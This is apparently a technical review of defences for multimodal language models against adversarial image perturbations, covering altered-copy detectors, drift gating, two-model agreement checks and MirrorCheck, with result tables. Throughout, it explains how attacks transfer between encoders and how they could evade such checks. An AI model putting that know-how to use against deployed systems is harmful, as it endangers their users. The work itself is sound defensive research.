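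1. Make ten altered copies by taking large crops, blacking out random pixels, blurring and applying JPEG compression. The encoder converts the original and the copies to vectors.
2. Compute the average similarity between the original's vector and those of the copies. If it is high enough, treat the picture as clean and let the model answer as usual.
3. Otherwise, have the model answer for the original and all ten copies, and apply JailGuard's divergence test to the answers. If they agree, return the answer for the original.
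4. If they still disagree, have a text-only step merge them. Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, receives the answers but not the picture, keeps what several of them mention and drops isolated details.

The operator sets the similarity threshold so that about 5% of clean pictures fail the first check. This requires no examples of attacks, but the right threshold depends on the kind of picture. When Kadvil and colleagues applied thresholds set on COCO photographs to the Flickr8k collection, the detector still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean pictures.

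In one example, the model described an attacked photograph of a snowy park as a coconut beauty product. For most of the altered copies, it described a wooden bench, snow and trees. A few descriptions also mentioned a bird or a green object in a tree. The merged caption included only the bench, snow and trees.

#### Results against three attacks

Kadvil and colleagues tested captioning on 1,000 COCO pictures, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Two of the attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the vision encoder's weights. M-Attack, a black-box attack, crops the picture repeatedly while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation still works after cropping. The scores measure how close the model's caption is in meaning to a human one, with 1 being a perfect match. Without an attack or a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.722, MiniGPT-v2 0.703 and Qwen3-VL-4B 0.723.

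| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothVLM | SmoothVLM with VALD's alterations | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| LLaVA, MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| LLaVA, M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| MiniGPT, MF-ii | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| MiniGPT, MixAttack | 0.305 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.709 |
| MiniGPT, M-Attack | 0.261 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.655 |
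| Qwen3, MF-ii | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3, MixAttack | 0.565 | 0.660 | 0.695 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3, M-Attack | 0.484 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.689 |

VALD and SmoothVLM both recover most of the loss in every row, although VALD merges the captions and SmoothVLM picks one. VALD's small lead narrows when both methods use the same alterations, so merging adds a fairly small improvement. Against M-Attack on LLaVA with a larger budget of 24/255, SmoothVLM was slightly better, scoring 0.648 to VALD's 0.623.

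The choice of alteration matters more. Under M-Attack, LLaVA scored 0.359 when it received only cropped copies, the same as with no defence, and 0.707 when it received only blurred copies. Blur alone did better than VALD's mixture against all three attacks. Kadvil and colleagues use the mixture because an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, and a single alteration can fail if the attacker has anticipated it, as M-Attack does with cropping.

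Ten copies is also about the right number against M-Attack. LLaVA's score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Against MF-ii, six copies were enough. More copies don't help if the model makes the same error on most of them. One noisy picture showed two motorcycles, but the model reported three for most of the altered copies, and three also appeared in the merged caption.

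VALD detected 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked pictures, depending on the model and attack, and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. Its detection rate was lowest for MixAttack on Qwen3. The attacks it missed seem to have been mostly harmless, because merging the answers for every picture raised Qwen3's score under MixAttack only from 0.704 to 0.705.

When 95% of the pictures were clean, only about 57% of those VALD flagged were attacks. VALD gives a merged answer when it flags a picture, so false alarms harm users less than they would with a detector that blocks suspicious inputs.

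VALD also did better than FARE, the adversarially trained encoder. Under MF-ii, LLaVA scored 0.570 with FARE and 0.716 with VALD. FARE was trained on perturbations of 4/255, a quarter of the size in this test. At 8/255 the scores were closer, at 0.617 and 0.726. All of these tests concern captions, so they don't show how well VALD would detect jailbreaks.

### Response profiles

A detector can also look for patterns that no single threshold captures. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) uses CLIP to score each picture's similarity to 70 general text prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The method then condenses these scores into a profile of 43 numbers.

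Most of the numbers describe how strongly the picture matches each category and how much the scores vary within it. Others measure whether prompts with related meanings get similar scores, as they usually should, and how far the scores lie from those of typical clean pictures. Two numbers measure how much CLIP's vector and the prompt scores change when the method shifts the picture slightly, blurs it mildly or changes its contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked examples, then classifies the profile.

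The researchers tested three versions of CLIP on three image collections with five attacks, one of which warps the picture instead of changing its colours directly. The AUC was between 91% and 99.95% when the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on PGD attacks, its AUC on the other four was still 90% to 99.8%. In a separate test with attacks that took the detector into account, the AUC was 77% to 86%.

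Instability across altered copies is one useful signal of an attack among several. In one test, with PGD attacks on small photographs, Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed the detector to flag 5% of clean pictures. With only category measurements from the unaltered picture, it caught 74% of attacks. Adding the two stability measurements raised this to 88%, a larger gain than any other group of measurements gave, and the full profile reached 93%. But category, relationship and typicality measurements together reached 87% without any altered copies.

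The profiles were more consistent than a simple detector that uses only the classifier's confidence. The simple detector did slightly better in several tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, but its AUC fell as low as 58% on another collection.

These experiments used CLIP as a classifier. The same measurements could be taken from any multimodal model with a CLIP encoder, but nobody has yet shown how well they predict a wrong caption or a successful jailbreak. The detector also needs attacked pictures for training, whereas VALD sets its first threshold using only clean pictures.

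### False stability

Feature squeezing, JailGuard and VALD all treat instability as the warning sign. In *Beyond False Stability*, from June 2026, Malik and colleagues show that this can be the wrong way round when the alteration is weak. They added random noise to clean and attacked pictures and measured the drift, the distance that CLIP's vector for the picture moves:

$$\tau(x) = \big\|F(x) - F(T(x))\big\|_2$$

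Here F is the vision encoder and T is the alteration. With weak noise, the vectors of attacked pictures moved slightly less than those of clean ones. This false stability makes the attacked pictures look safer by this measure. As the noise became stronger, the order reversed, and attacked pictures drifted much further. The same reversal occurred with both uniform and Gaussian noise and with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Strong changes to colour or geometry also made attacked pictures drift further than clean ones.

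The proposed explanation is that the attack moves the picture's vector into a small, isolated region, far from the vectors of normal pictures. Weak noise leaves the vector inside that region, so it hardly moves. Strong noise pushes it out, and it moves a long way back towards the vectors of clean pictures with the same noise. A clean picture's vector lies in a broad region of similar pictures, so it moves more gradually as the noise increases.

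Because of this reversal, the strength of the alteration is critical. If the blur or compression is too weak, attacked pictures may pass the stability test more easily than clean ones. Kadvil and colleagues similarly found that stronger alterations can work better for recovering captions. Under M-Attack, widening the blur raised LLaVA's score from 0.600 to 0.707. But cropping and masking worked best when mild, and JailGuard's rotations show that an alteration can be too strong. Response profiles use weak alterations, but the reversal may affect them less because a trained network can learn to treat unusually low drift as suspicious too.

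#### Drift gating

An earlier defence for CLIP, Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), looked for false stability. It added weak noise to a picture and treated unusually little movement in the picture's vector as evidence of an attack. It then changed the pixels of flagged pictures to move their vectors as far as possible from where they started. But weak noise moves the vectors of clean and attacked pictures by similar amounts, so false alarms were common.

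Malik and colleagues replace this test with one that uses strong noise. Their method, drift gating, adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 to a copy of the picture and measures the drift. If the drift exceeds 0.85, the picture goes to whichever defence the operator has chosen. Otherwise, CLIP processes the original picture as usual. The gate needs no training and adds only one extra run of the encoder.

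The new gate was tested on eight image collections, using PGD attacks with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255. CLIP alone classified 76.1% of clean pictures correctly but only 0.01% of attacked ones. Adding TTC with its original test gave 61.7% on clean pictures and 69.7% on attacked ones. With the new gate, TTC reached 73.2% and 69.6%, so the gate recovered most of the accuracy lost on clean pictures while protection stayed nearly the same.

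The gate also helped a second defence, AOM, which shifts a picture's vector towards the average of its noisy copies, or past it at high settings. At its strongest setting, AOM classified 55.2% of clean and 73.9% of attacked pictures correctly. Gating raised accuracy on clean pictures to 72.9% and lowered it on attacked ones to 72.6%. Overall, the gate still flagged about 10% of clean pictures, which the defence then altered.

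The gate doesn't work with every encoder. In FARE and DeltaCLIP, both adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked pictures drifted by almost the same amount, whatever the strength of the noise. This supports the explanation of false stability, since adversarial training should remove the isolated regions that attacks exploit. An operator who already uses a robust encoder therefore can't rely on drift to decide which pictures need further protection.

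## Can two different architectures check each other?

The detectors in the previous section pass every altered copy through the same model, so a perturbation that survives the alterations can produce the same wrong answer each time. A two-architecture check leaves the picture alone and adds a second, differently built model. Both models receive the same picture x and question q, and a comparison step measures how similar their answers are. With A and B for the two models, S for the similarity and τ for the threshold, the system returns

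$$\begin{cases} A(x,q) & \text{if } S\big(A(x,q),\,B(x,q)\big) \ge \tau \\ \text{the fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fallback might be a person, a refusal or a slower defence such as purification.

To get past this check, an attack must make both models give matching wrong answers. If a perturbation makes one model report a railway station and the other a bowl of soup, both are wrong, but their answers differ, so the system detects the attack. Yes-or-no questions are harder to protect because they have only one wrong answer, so any perturbation that makes both models answer wrongly passes the check.

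The comparison can also take place between two vision encoders, before any text exists. Their vectors can't be compared directly, because each encoder has its own way of representing a picture and often its own vector length. Malik and colleagues trained a translation between encoders for another purpose. They took an encoder φ_r and learned a matrix W that maps its vectors as closely as possible onto CLIP's vectors φ_c for the same pictures. An encoder-level check could use the same matrix to compute

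$$\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\; W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

and flag pictures for which this value is unusually low. Malik and colleagues used the translation to predict which encoders would work well in a multimodal model. How well it would detect attacks is an open question.

The two-architecture check is easy to confuse with the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as a defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. In that pattern, one language model reads untrusted content without access to tools, and a second model uses the tools but never sees that content. Nothing compares the two models' answers, and they could be copies of the same model.

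### Earlier uses of the idea

Speech recognition provided a favourable early test. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2019) gave the same recording to several different speech recognisers and compared the transcripts. Perturbations computed against one recogniser rarely had the same effect on the others. Their system, MVP-EARS, correctly classified 99.88% of recordings as attacked or harmless.

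Transcripts are unusually easy to compare because a clear recording has essentially one correct transcript. Two good speech recognisers should therefore produce nearly the same words, whereas two captioning models may describe the same image differently.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) combined two kinds of image classifier. A convolutional network applies small filters to neighbouring pixels and builds up larger patterns layer by layer. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Perturbations did not readily transfer between the two kinds. The combination was very robust against black-box attackers and kept its accuracy on unaltered images, but it was not secure against an attacker who had the weights of both networks.

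Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues suggested this defence for multimodal language models in October 2023, in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote that they knew of no established defence designed for such models, and listed methods from other fields that they thought might carry over. One was to combine vision and language models with diverse architectures, because an attacker would find it harder to deceive all of them at once. They didn't test this.

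### Do perturbations transfer between encoders?

The check is useful only if attacks on one model transfer poorly to the other. Malik and colleagues measured transfer by building four versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different vision encoders. They computed untargeted perturbations on each version and tested them on all four.

One version used ordinary CLIP and another used FARE, which is CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning. The other two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders adversarially trained on a much larger scale. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions at a budget of 8/255.

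| Perturbation computed on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.49 | 117.94 | 108.43 | 110.40 |
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

Perturbations that ruined the CLIP version's captions hardly affected those of the other three versions. On VQAv2, which tests answers to questions about pictures, perturbations computed on CLIP lowered the other versions' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The versions shared a language model, but this evidently did little to help the perturbations transfer. A useful second model therefore needs a different encoder, and changing only the language model is unlikely to be enough.

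Models with different names can share an encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5-7B have different language models and feed visual information into them in different ways, but Malik and colleagues note that both use the same CLIP encoder. An attack on that encoder would damage the input to both language models, so an operator who paired them might wrongly believe that the two were independent.

Malik and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer well within an encoder family and poorly between families, but their figures only partly support this. Within the CLIP family, transfer was strong in only one direction. Perturbations computed on FARE cut the CLIP version's score by almost two thirds, while those computed on CLIP cut FARE's by only 3%. Perturbations computed on either AdvXL encoder lowered the other's score by about 14% and FARE's by slightly more, 15–18%, even though FARE belongs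 to the CLIP family.

Adversarial training may explain this pattern better than architecture does. FARE has the same architecture as CLIP, but it was trained to resist perturbations like those computed on CLIP. It is not surprising that a perturbation strong enough to overcome that resistance also damages ordinary CLIP. The AdvXL encoders had similar training. The experiment didn't pair two ordinary encoders from different families, so the results can't show how much protection a difference in architecture would provide by itself.

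That missing comparison matters because ordinary encoders are all fragile when an attacker targets them directly. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built four models with the same language model but different encoders: CLIP, SigLIP (trained, like CLIP, on pictures with text), DINOv2 (trained on pictures without captions) and an encoder trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Under a 100-step APGD attack at 8/255, their COCO scores fell from 102–119 to 2–7. A check built from two of these encoders would therefore work only if an attack made for one failed against the other.

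### Why transfer is often poor, and how attackers improve it

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) investigated why perturbations computed on one encoder often fail against other multimodal models. For each model, they ranked the patches of each picture by their importance to that model. They then compared the top fifth for different models, dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in either.

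Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would overlap by about 0.11 on this measure, because they would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. The overlap between SigLIP and the larger of two CLIP encoders was 0.156, only slightly above chance. The overlap between that CLIP encoder and LLaVA while it wrote its answer was 0.112, about what chance would give. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation where one encoder is most sensitive may therefore miss the parts of the picture that another model relies on.

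The same analysis suggests a way to improve transfer. Any model that correctly describes a photograph of a dog has to use the part of the picture that contains the dog. Zhang and colleagues' attack finds the regions of a picture that match a written description of it, uses more of the perturbation budget there, and optimises the perturbation to disrupt the match between the picture and its description. They report that this transfers better than earlier encoder-based attacks, both to open models with different architectures and to commercial models.

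An attacker can also optimise one perturbation against several encoders at once, and only has to include encoders that resemble those in both deployed models. Malik and colleagues used such an attack as a further test, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It targeted several vision transformers, including SigLIP, and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, so it covered both architecture types in the 2021 study.

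Many transfer attacks count as successful if the second model gives any wrong answer, but that isn't enough to get past the check. If the two models misdescribe the picture differently, their descriptions disagree and the fallback still runs. Targeted attacks that make both models describe the same false scene are more dangerous. The transfer scores above don't measure this danger, because a low CIDEr score shows that captions are wrong but not whether they agree.

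### Why two encoders in one model are not a check

Some multimodal models already contain two vision encoders. The model combines their vectors and passes them to a single language model, which writes one answer. This often improves performance on clean pictures, but it doesn't necessarily provide the same protection as a two-architecture check.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this with an experiment that gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. They combined DINOv2 with either CLIP or SigLIP and used APGD, with a budget of 8/255, to perturb only the copy of the picture that went to DINOv2. The other encoder received the clean picture.

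| Encoders | COCO, clean | COCO, DINOv2 input attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, DINOv2 input attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 + CLIP | 113.75 | 5.99 | 74.35% | 30.29% |
| DINOv2 + SigLIP | 125.94 | 25.23 | 79.39% | 37.75% |

The language model received undamaged vectors from CLIP but still wrote captions that scored only 5.99. SigLIP helped more, but the model lost four fifths of its COCO score. A weak one-step attack did much less damage, leaving scores of 100.75 and 109.79. Strong attacks evidently find DINOv2 vectors that override the information from the other encoder.

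A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the language model adds up the evidence for the right answer from both encoders, and each normally contributes 3 points. If the attacker can push one contribution to −10, the total falls to −7, even though the other encoder still contributes 3. Comparing two separate answers limits this effect, because a perturbation that corrupts only one model's answer, even completely, can at most make the two answers disagree.

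Ordinary training doesn't prepare a fused model for this situation either. Both encoders process the same clean picture, so the language model isn't trained to treat a conflict between their outputs as a possible sign of attack.

In a real attack, both encoders receive the perturbed picture. Malik and colleagues tested this case and found that a fused model was about as robust as its weaker encoder. On COCO under attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 75.58 with AdvXL-G, 8.36 with CLIP and 10.88 with both. On clean pictures, the fused model scored 125.94, close to the 126.49 of CLIP alone. Combining the two AdvXL encoders gave a score of 77.09 under attack, but each of them was already robust alone.

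An operator with two such encoders could use them as a check by giving each its own language model, or by using a translation like the one described above to compare their outputs before fusion. Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one is not enough by itself.

### How often do two models disagree about harmless pictures?

Models also disagree when nobody is attacking them. Suppose one model answers 80% of harmless questions correctly, the other answers 78% correctly, and their errors are independent.

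| Outcome | Calculation | Share of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 × 0.78 | 62.4% |
| Only the first right | 0.80 × 0.22 | 17.6% |
| Only the second right | 0.20 × 0.78 | 15.6% |
| Both wrong | 0.20 × 0.22 | 4.4% |

A strict check flags the second and third outcomes, which make up 33.2% of harmless questions. It also flags the fourth whenever the two wrong answers differ, so the total could reach 37.6%. At that rate, refusing to answer or sending the question to a human reviewer would be a poor fallback.

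In practice, the two models' errors are correlated, which usually makes them disagree less often. A blurred photograph is difficult for any model, and an ambiguous question may lead both to the same mistake. If the second model failed on every question that the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer each time, they would disagree on only 2% of questions. An operator can measure the actual disagreement rate by running both models on ordinary pictures, without examples of attacks.

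Two models with the same encoder and similar training data tend to make the same mistakes on harmless pictures, which keeps false alarms low, but they are also more likely to fail in the same way under attack. Very different models are better at exposing attacks but more likely to disagree about ordinary pictures. The ideal pair would agree on nearly everything except attacked pictures, which requires both models to be highly accurate.

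The comparison rule can also be less strict, and it has to be for free text. A lower similarity threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, particularly those that change one important detail, because sentences such as "a woman holding a phone" and "a woman holding a gun" are nearly identical.

### Which of the two is right?

A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. In the example above, exactly one model is right on 33.2% of the harmless questions. The more accurate model is the right one in 53% of those cases (17.6 of the 33.2 percentage points), so choosing its answer is hardly better than choosing at random. If there is an attack, the operator usually doesn't know which model the attacker used to compute it. The disagreement might also come from an ordinary error by either model, with no attack involved.

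A third model can break the tie by majority vote, as long as the attack fools only one of the three. If the attack makes two of them give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

It also helps if one model is known to be more robust than the other. Malik and colleagues' transfer figures suggest a way to use this, though they didn't test it as a defence. An operator could deploy LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, run the FARE version as a second model, and return FARE's answer whenever the two disagree. The CLIP version scored 1.95 and the FARE version 114.07 when the perturbation was computed on CLIP at 8/255, so FARE's answer would nearly always be better. FARE is somewhat less accurate on harmless pictures, but the system would use its answer only when the models disagreed.

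This arrangement relies on the attacker targeting CLIP. Perturbations computed on FARE cut both versions' scores, to 19.13 for FARE and 44.90 for CLIP. The check might still detect a difference between the two bad captions, but it would then return the worse one.

### A direct test with five models

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) included a direct version of the check, called "Naive", as a baseline for its own method. The baseline gave the same input to five multimodal models, including the one under attack, and flagged the input if their responses differed significantly. The test sets contained 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

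Across twelve combinations of model and attack, the five-model check had an accuracy of 57% to 70%, with an average of 64%. On an evenly divided test set, the accuracy also determines how far the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

With an accuracy of 64%, the share of attacks the check catches is 28 percentage points higher than the share of harmless pictures it flags. If it caught 60% of attacks, for example, it would also flag about 32% of harmless pictures.

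Using more models makes false alarms more likely if the rule requires them all to agree. If five models make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, all five would be right on only 33% of questions. A rule based on a significant difference is more tolerant, but five models still have more ways to disagree than two.

In the same comparison, detectors that gave one model altered copies of the input did much better. JailGuard, adapted to these attacks, was 79% to 89% accurate. Answers from the same model tend to share its vocabulary, level of detail and usual mistakes, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the alteration. Different models describe even a clean picture differently, which can hide the effect of an attack.

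This is evidence against the simplest form of the check, but it is not decisive. Fares and colleagues had little reason to optimise a baseline that competed with their own method. A well-chosen pair of accurate models, with a comparison rule designed to ignore differences in wording, might do considerably better. Many of the models they tested were also early ones, such as BLIP and MiniGPT-4, which make more mistakes on clean pictures than current models do.

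### Using CLIP as the second model

Differences in wording disappear when both models choose from the same list of labels. *Robust Image Classification with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Villani et al., 2024) uses this in Multi-Shield, a defence for ordinary image classifiers. The classifier chooses a label, and CLIP compares the same picture with written descriptions of the classes. If the two results don't match, the system declines to classify the picture. The classifier and CLIP learned from different data in different ways, so an attack on the classifier may not affect CLIP. However, CLIP is itself highly vulnerable, which makes it easier for an attacker to target both.

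One way to extend this to multimodal language models is to have CLIP measure how well a generated caption matches the picture. Fares and colleagues tested this as another baseline, and it was only 51% to 62% accurate. They cite earlier evidence that models like CLIP have trouble with verbs and spatial relationships and largely ignore word order, so they barely distinguish "a dog chasing a man" from "a man chasing a dog".

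### MirrorCheck: turning the caption back into a picture

MirrorCheck avoids comparing a picture with text by generating a second picture from the model's answer. If the answer describes the original picture correctly, the two pictures should have similar content. If an attack has made the model describe something else, the generated picture will show that instead. The basic method has four steps:

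1. The multimodal model describes the suspect picture.
2. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from that description.
3. An image encoder converts both pictures to vectors.
4. If the cosine similarity between the vectors is below a threshold, the system flags the original picture.

Suppose a photograph of horses carries a perturbation that makes the model describe a railway station. The generator draws a station, the encoder's vectors for the station and the horses have little similarity, and the system flags the photograph. The generated picture doesn't need to reproduce the original closely, because another photograph of horses would have a fairly similar vector even if its colours and background were different.

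The image encoder is the second model here, because it processes the suspect picture independently of the multimodal model. MirrorCheck therefore still depends on the attack transferring poorly to the encoder. If the same perturbation makes the encoder represent the horses as a railway station, the vector for the suspect picture will resemble the vector for the generated station, and MirrorCheck will miss the attack. Fares and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the similarity over several encoders.

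They also developed a randomised version. For each picture, it randomly chooses an image generator and between one and ten encoders, then adds slight random noise to the encoders' weights. The protected model is left unchanged. The randomness is meant to make the check harder to anticipate, which matters mainly for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

#### How well does it detect attacks?

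The table shows detection accuracy on evenly divided test sets for part of the main comparison. The transfer attack computes its perturbation on a separate encoder, and the query attack also uses the target model's responses. These two attacks are targeted, and the other two are untargeted.

| Model and attack | Five models | CLIP with caption | JailGuard | MirrorCheck, basic | MirrorCheck, randomised |
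|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, query attack | 65% | 57% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| BLIP-2, transfer attack | 70% | 62% | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| BLIP-2, Attack-Bard | 65% | 58% | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Img2Prompt, transfer attack | 61% | 56% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | 62% | 52% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, Attack-MMFM | 60% | 51% | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer attack | 57% | 51% | 85% | 66% | 67% |

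MirrorCheck did far better than the direct five-model check, so what a check compares matters a lot. In the last three rows, though, it only tied with JailGuard on LLaVA and was clearly worse on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4. These results contradict Fares and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms the other methods.

The similarity scores explain some of this variation. In one setting with a single encoder, the average similarity for BLIP-2 fell from 0.729 on clean pictures to 0.380 under the query attack. For MiniGPT-4, it fell only from 0.651 to 0.568, so no threshold could separate clean pictures from attacked ones well.

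The task may partly explain this. The tests on LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4 used visual question answering, whereas most of the best results came from captioning. An answer such as "two" or "on the left" gives an image generator little to draw. An operator could ask for a separate caption and check that, but a correct caption wouldn't prove that the answer to the user's question was correct.

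The reported figures for the randomised version are also somewhat favourable. Fares and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of noise level and number of encoders, and in ten of the twelve comparisons they report a figure that matches the best of the fifteen. An operator has to choose one combination in advance and may get a worse result. The difference is usually modest. For BLIP-2 under the transfer attack, for example, accuracy ranged from 89% to 94% across the combinations.

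The choice of threshold is a larger concern. Fares and colleagues chose the value that maximised the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. This method requires examples of attacked pictures. It also gives the two rates equal weight, which suits a test set in which half of the pictures are attacks. When attacks are rare, an operator would need a threshold that flags far fewer pictures, and the system would then miss more attacks.

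MirrorCheck also compares only the general content of the two pictures. If an attack changes the number on a road sign or the dose on a medicine label, the generated picture may still look very similar to the original. A second multimodal model that answers the same question could detect such a change if it reads small text reliably.

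## What do harmless inputs lose?

Many defences process every picture, and nearly all pictures are harmless. People who submit harmless pictures can lose out in three ways. An alteration may remove a detail that the answer depends on, a detector may mistake the picture for an attack, or the model may refuse a reasonable request. These losses need separate measurements, because a defence can avoid one and still cause another. For example, a detector that doesn't alter pictures may still block many harmless ones.

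### How do defences try to spare harmless requests?

The simplest precaution is to alter the input only mildly, as SmoothShift does with filters that preserve edges. Another is to leave the user's text unchanged, as SmoothGuard does by adding noise only to copies of the picture. Su and colleagues chose this design because performance dropped severely when they altered the text as well. A photograph of a dog contains far more pixels than anyone needs to recognise the dog, but changing one word of a question can change its meaning.

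PDA leaves the picture unchanged and rewords the question instead. To limit the risk, Xu and colleagues instruct the language model that rewords it to preserve names, quantities and negations, and to add no facts.

Drift gating and VALD intervene only when a picture looks suspicious, so most harmless pictures reach the model unaltered. If VALD flags a harmless picture but the answers for its copies agree, it still returns the original answer, so the false alarm only adds computation. By contrast, SmoothGuard may give the user an answer based on a noisy copy even when the answers for all ten copies agree, although one of those copies is unaltered.

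### How much detail do altered pictures lose?

Chen and colleagues also tested every defence in their comparison on unattacked pictures. The COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and the other scores are percentage accuracy.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr30k | LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 |
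|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 115.13 | 82.45 | 48.61 | 76.40 | 71.10 | 80.44 | 76.47 | 75.82 |
| Quantisation | 116.02 | 81.87 | 48.04 | 76.24 | 70.36 | 79.91 | 76.40 | 75.33 |
| Total variation | 114.48 | 82.29 | 46.32 | 76.09 | 68.38 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 74.96 |
| Frequency compression | 115.35 | 78.45 | 35.69 | 74.60 | 54.91 | 78.30 | 69.25 | 73.63 |
| BaRT | 114.05 | 81.75 | 44.45 | 75.31 | 65.67 | 78.73 | 74.80 | 74.13 |
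| DPS | 104.16 | 74.35 | 43.84 | 70.68 | 61.68 | 72.86 | 61.69 | 65.49 |
| F3 | 100.72 | 65.67 | 31.58 | 68.24 | 36.94 | 66.08 | 51.86 | 64.20 |
| ET3 | 113.36 | 82.36 | 47.65 | 75.74 | 70.63 | 80.42 | 76.55 | 75.75 |
| TTC | 111.14 | 79.89 | 47.30 | 75.40 | 66.92 | 78.10 | 71.78 | 72.40 |
| AOM | 111.98 | 80.69 | 46.89 | 75.70 | 63.56 | 76.94 | 73.92 | 75.28 |
| SmoothShift | 114.25 | 80.14 | 45.78 | 75.71 | 66.88 | 79.07 | 74.89 | 74.82 |

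The largest losses are on TextVQA, which requires reading. LLaVA's accuracy falls from 48.61% to 45.78% with SmoothShift, 35.69% with frequency compression and 31.58% with F3. Qwen's falls from 71.10% to 66.88%, 54.91% and 36.94% respectively, so F3 almost halves its accuracy. On VQAv2, SmoothShift lowers the three models' accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points, and frequency compression lowers it by about 2. Frequency compression slightly raises LLaVA's COCO score.

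#### Why does reading suffer most?

Text in a photograph covers few pixels. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, so a letter 30 pixels tall in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 10 pixels, with strokes one or two pixels thick. Frequency compression removes such fine detail, but a bus covers thousands of pixels, and its shape and colour survive. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that TextVQA relies more on fine visual detail.

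The scoring makes the difference larger. An answer earns credit only if it matches an answer written by human annotators, so misreading "24" as "21" earns nothing. Many VQAv2 questions ask for a colour, a count or a yes or no, and a model can usually still answer them correctly from a slightly blurred picture. A caption can leave out the text in the image and still score well.

SmoothShift's spatial transformations lower accuracy on text more than its smoothing filters do, though. LLaVA scored 47.94% on TextVQA when Chen and colleagues used only the smoothing filters, and 46.77% when they used only the spatial transformations. Blended pixels, smaller letters or words split between opposite edges of the picture could explain the loss, but the results don't separate these causes.

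F3 substantially lowers scores on every test set. LLaVA's caption scores fall by 14 points on COCO and 17 on Flickr30k, and the three models' VQAv2 scores fall by 8 to 14 percentage points. A harmless picture has no damage for F3's counter-perturbation to undo, so the counter-perturbation only adds noise.

DPS also lowers scores more than most of the filters do, although it gives the model the full, unaltered picture for the final answer. With DPS, InternVL loses almost 15 points on TextVQA and 10 on VQAv2. This is probably because some crops lead to wrong answers, for example by cutting through a sign, and DPS then passes those answers to the model as evidence.

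#### When is the loss worth paying?

A small loss on harmless pictures isn't much of an achievement if the defence hardly works. Quantisation and ET3 have two of the best sets of clean scores in the table but gave little protection in the same researchers' attack tests. One way to weigh the two is to ask how common attacks must be before an always-on defence raises average accuracy. If it costs L points on each harmless picture and gains G points on each attacked one, it breaks even when the share of attacked pictures is

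$$a^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For LLaVA and attacks at 4/255, Chen and colleagues' scores give these break-even shares:

| | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 9% | 1% |
| SmoothShift | 8% | 2% |
| Frequency compression | 42% | 5% |
| F3 | 62% | 22% |

On questions about writing in pictures, F3 lowers average accuracy unless most of the pictures are attacks. Even SmoothShift lowers it unless at least about one picture in twelve is an attack. This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but an operator may reasonably accept many misread shop signs to prevent one false medical warning chosen by an attacker. If attacks are rare and most errors matter about equally, it is better to alter only suspicious pictures.

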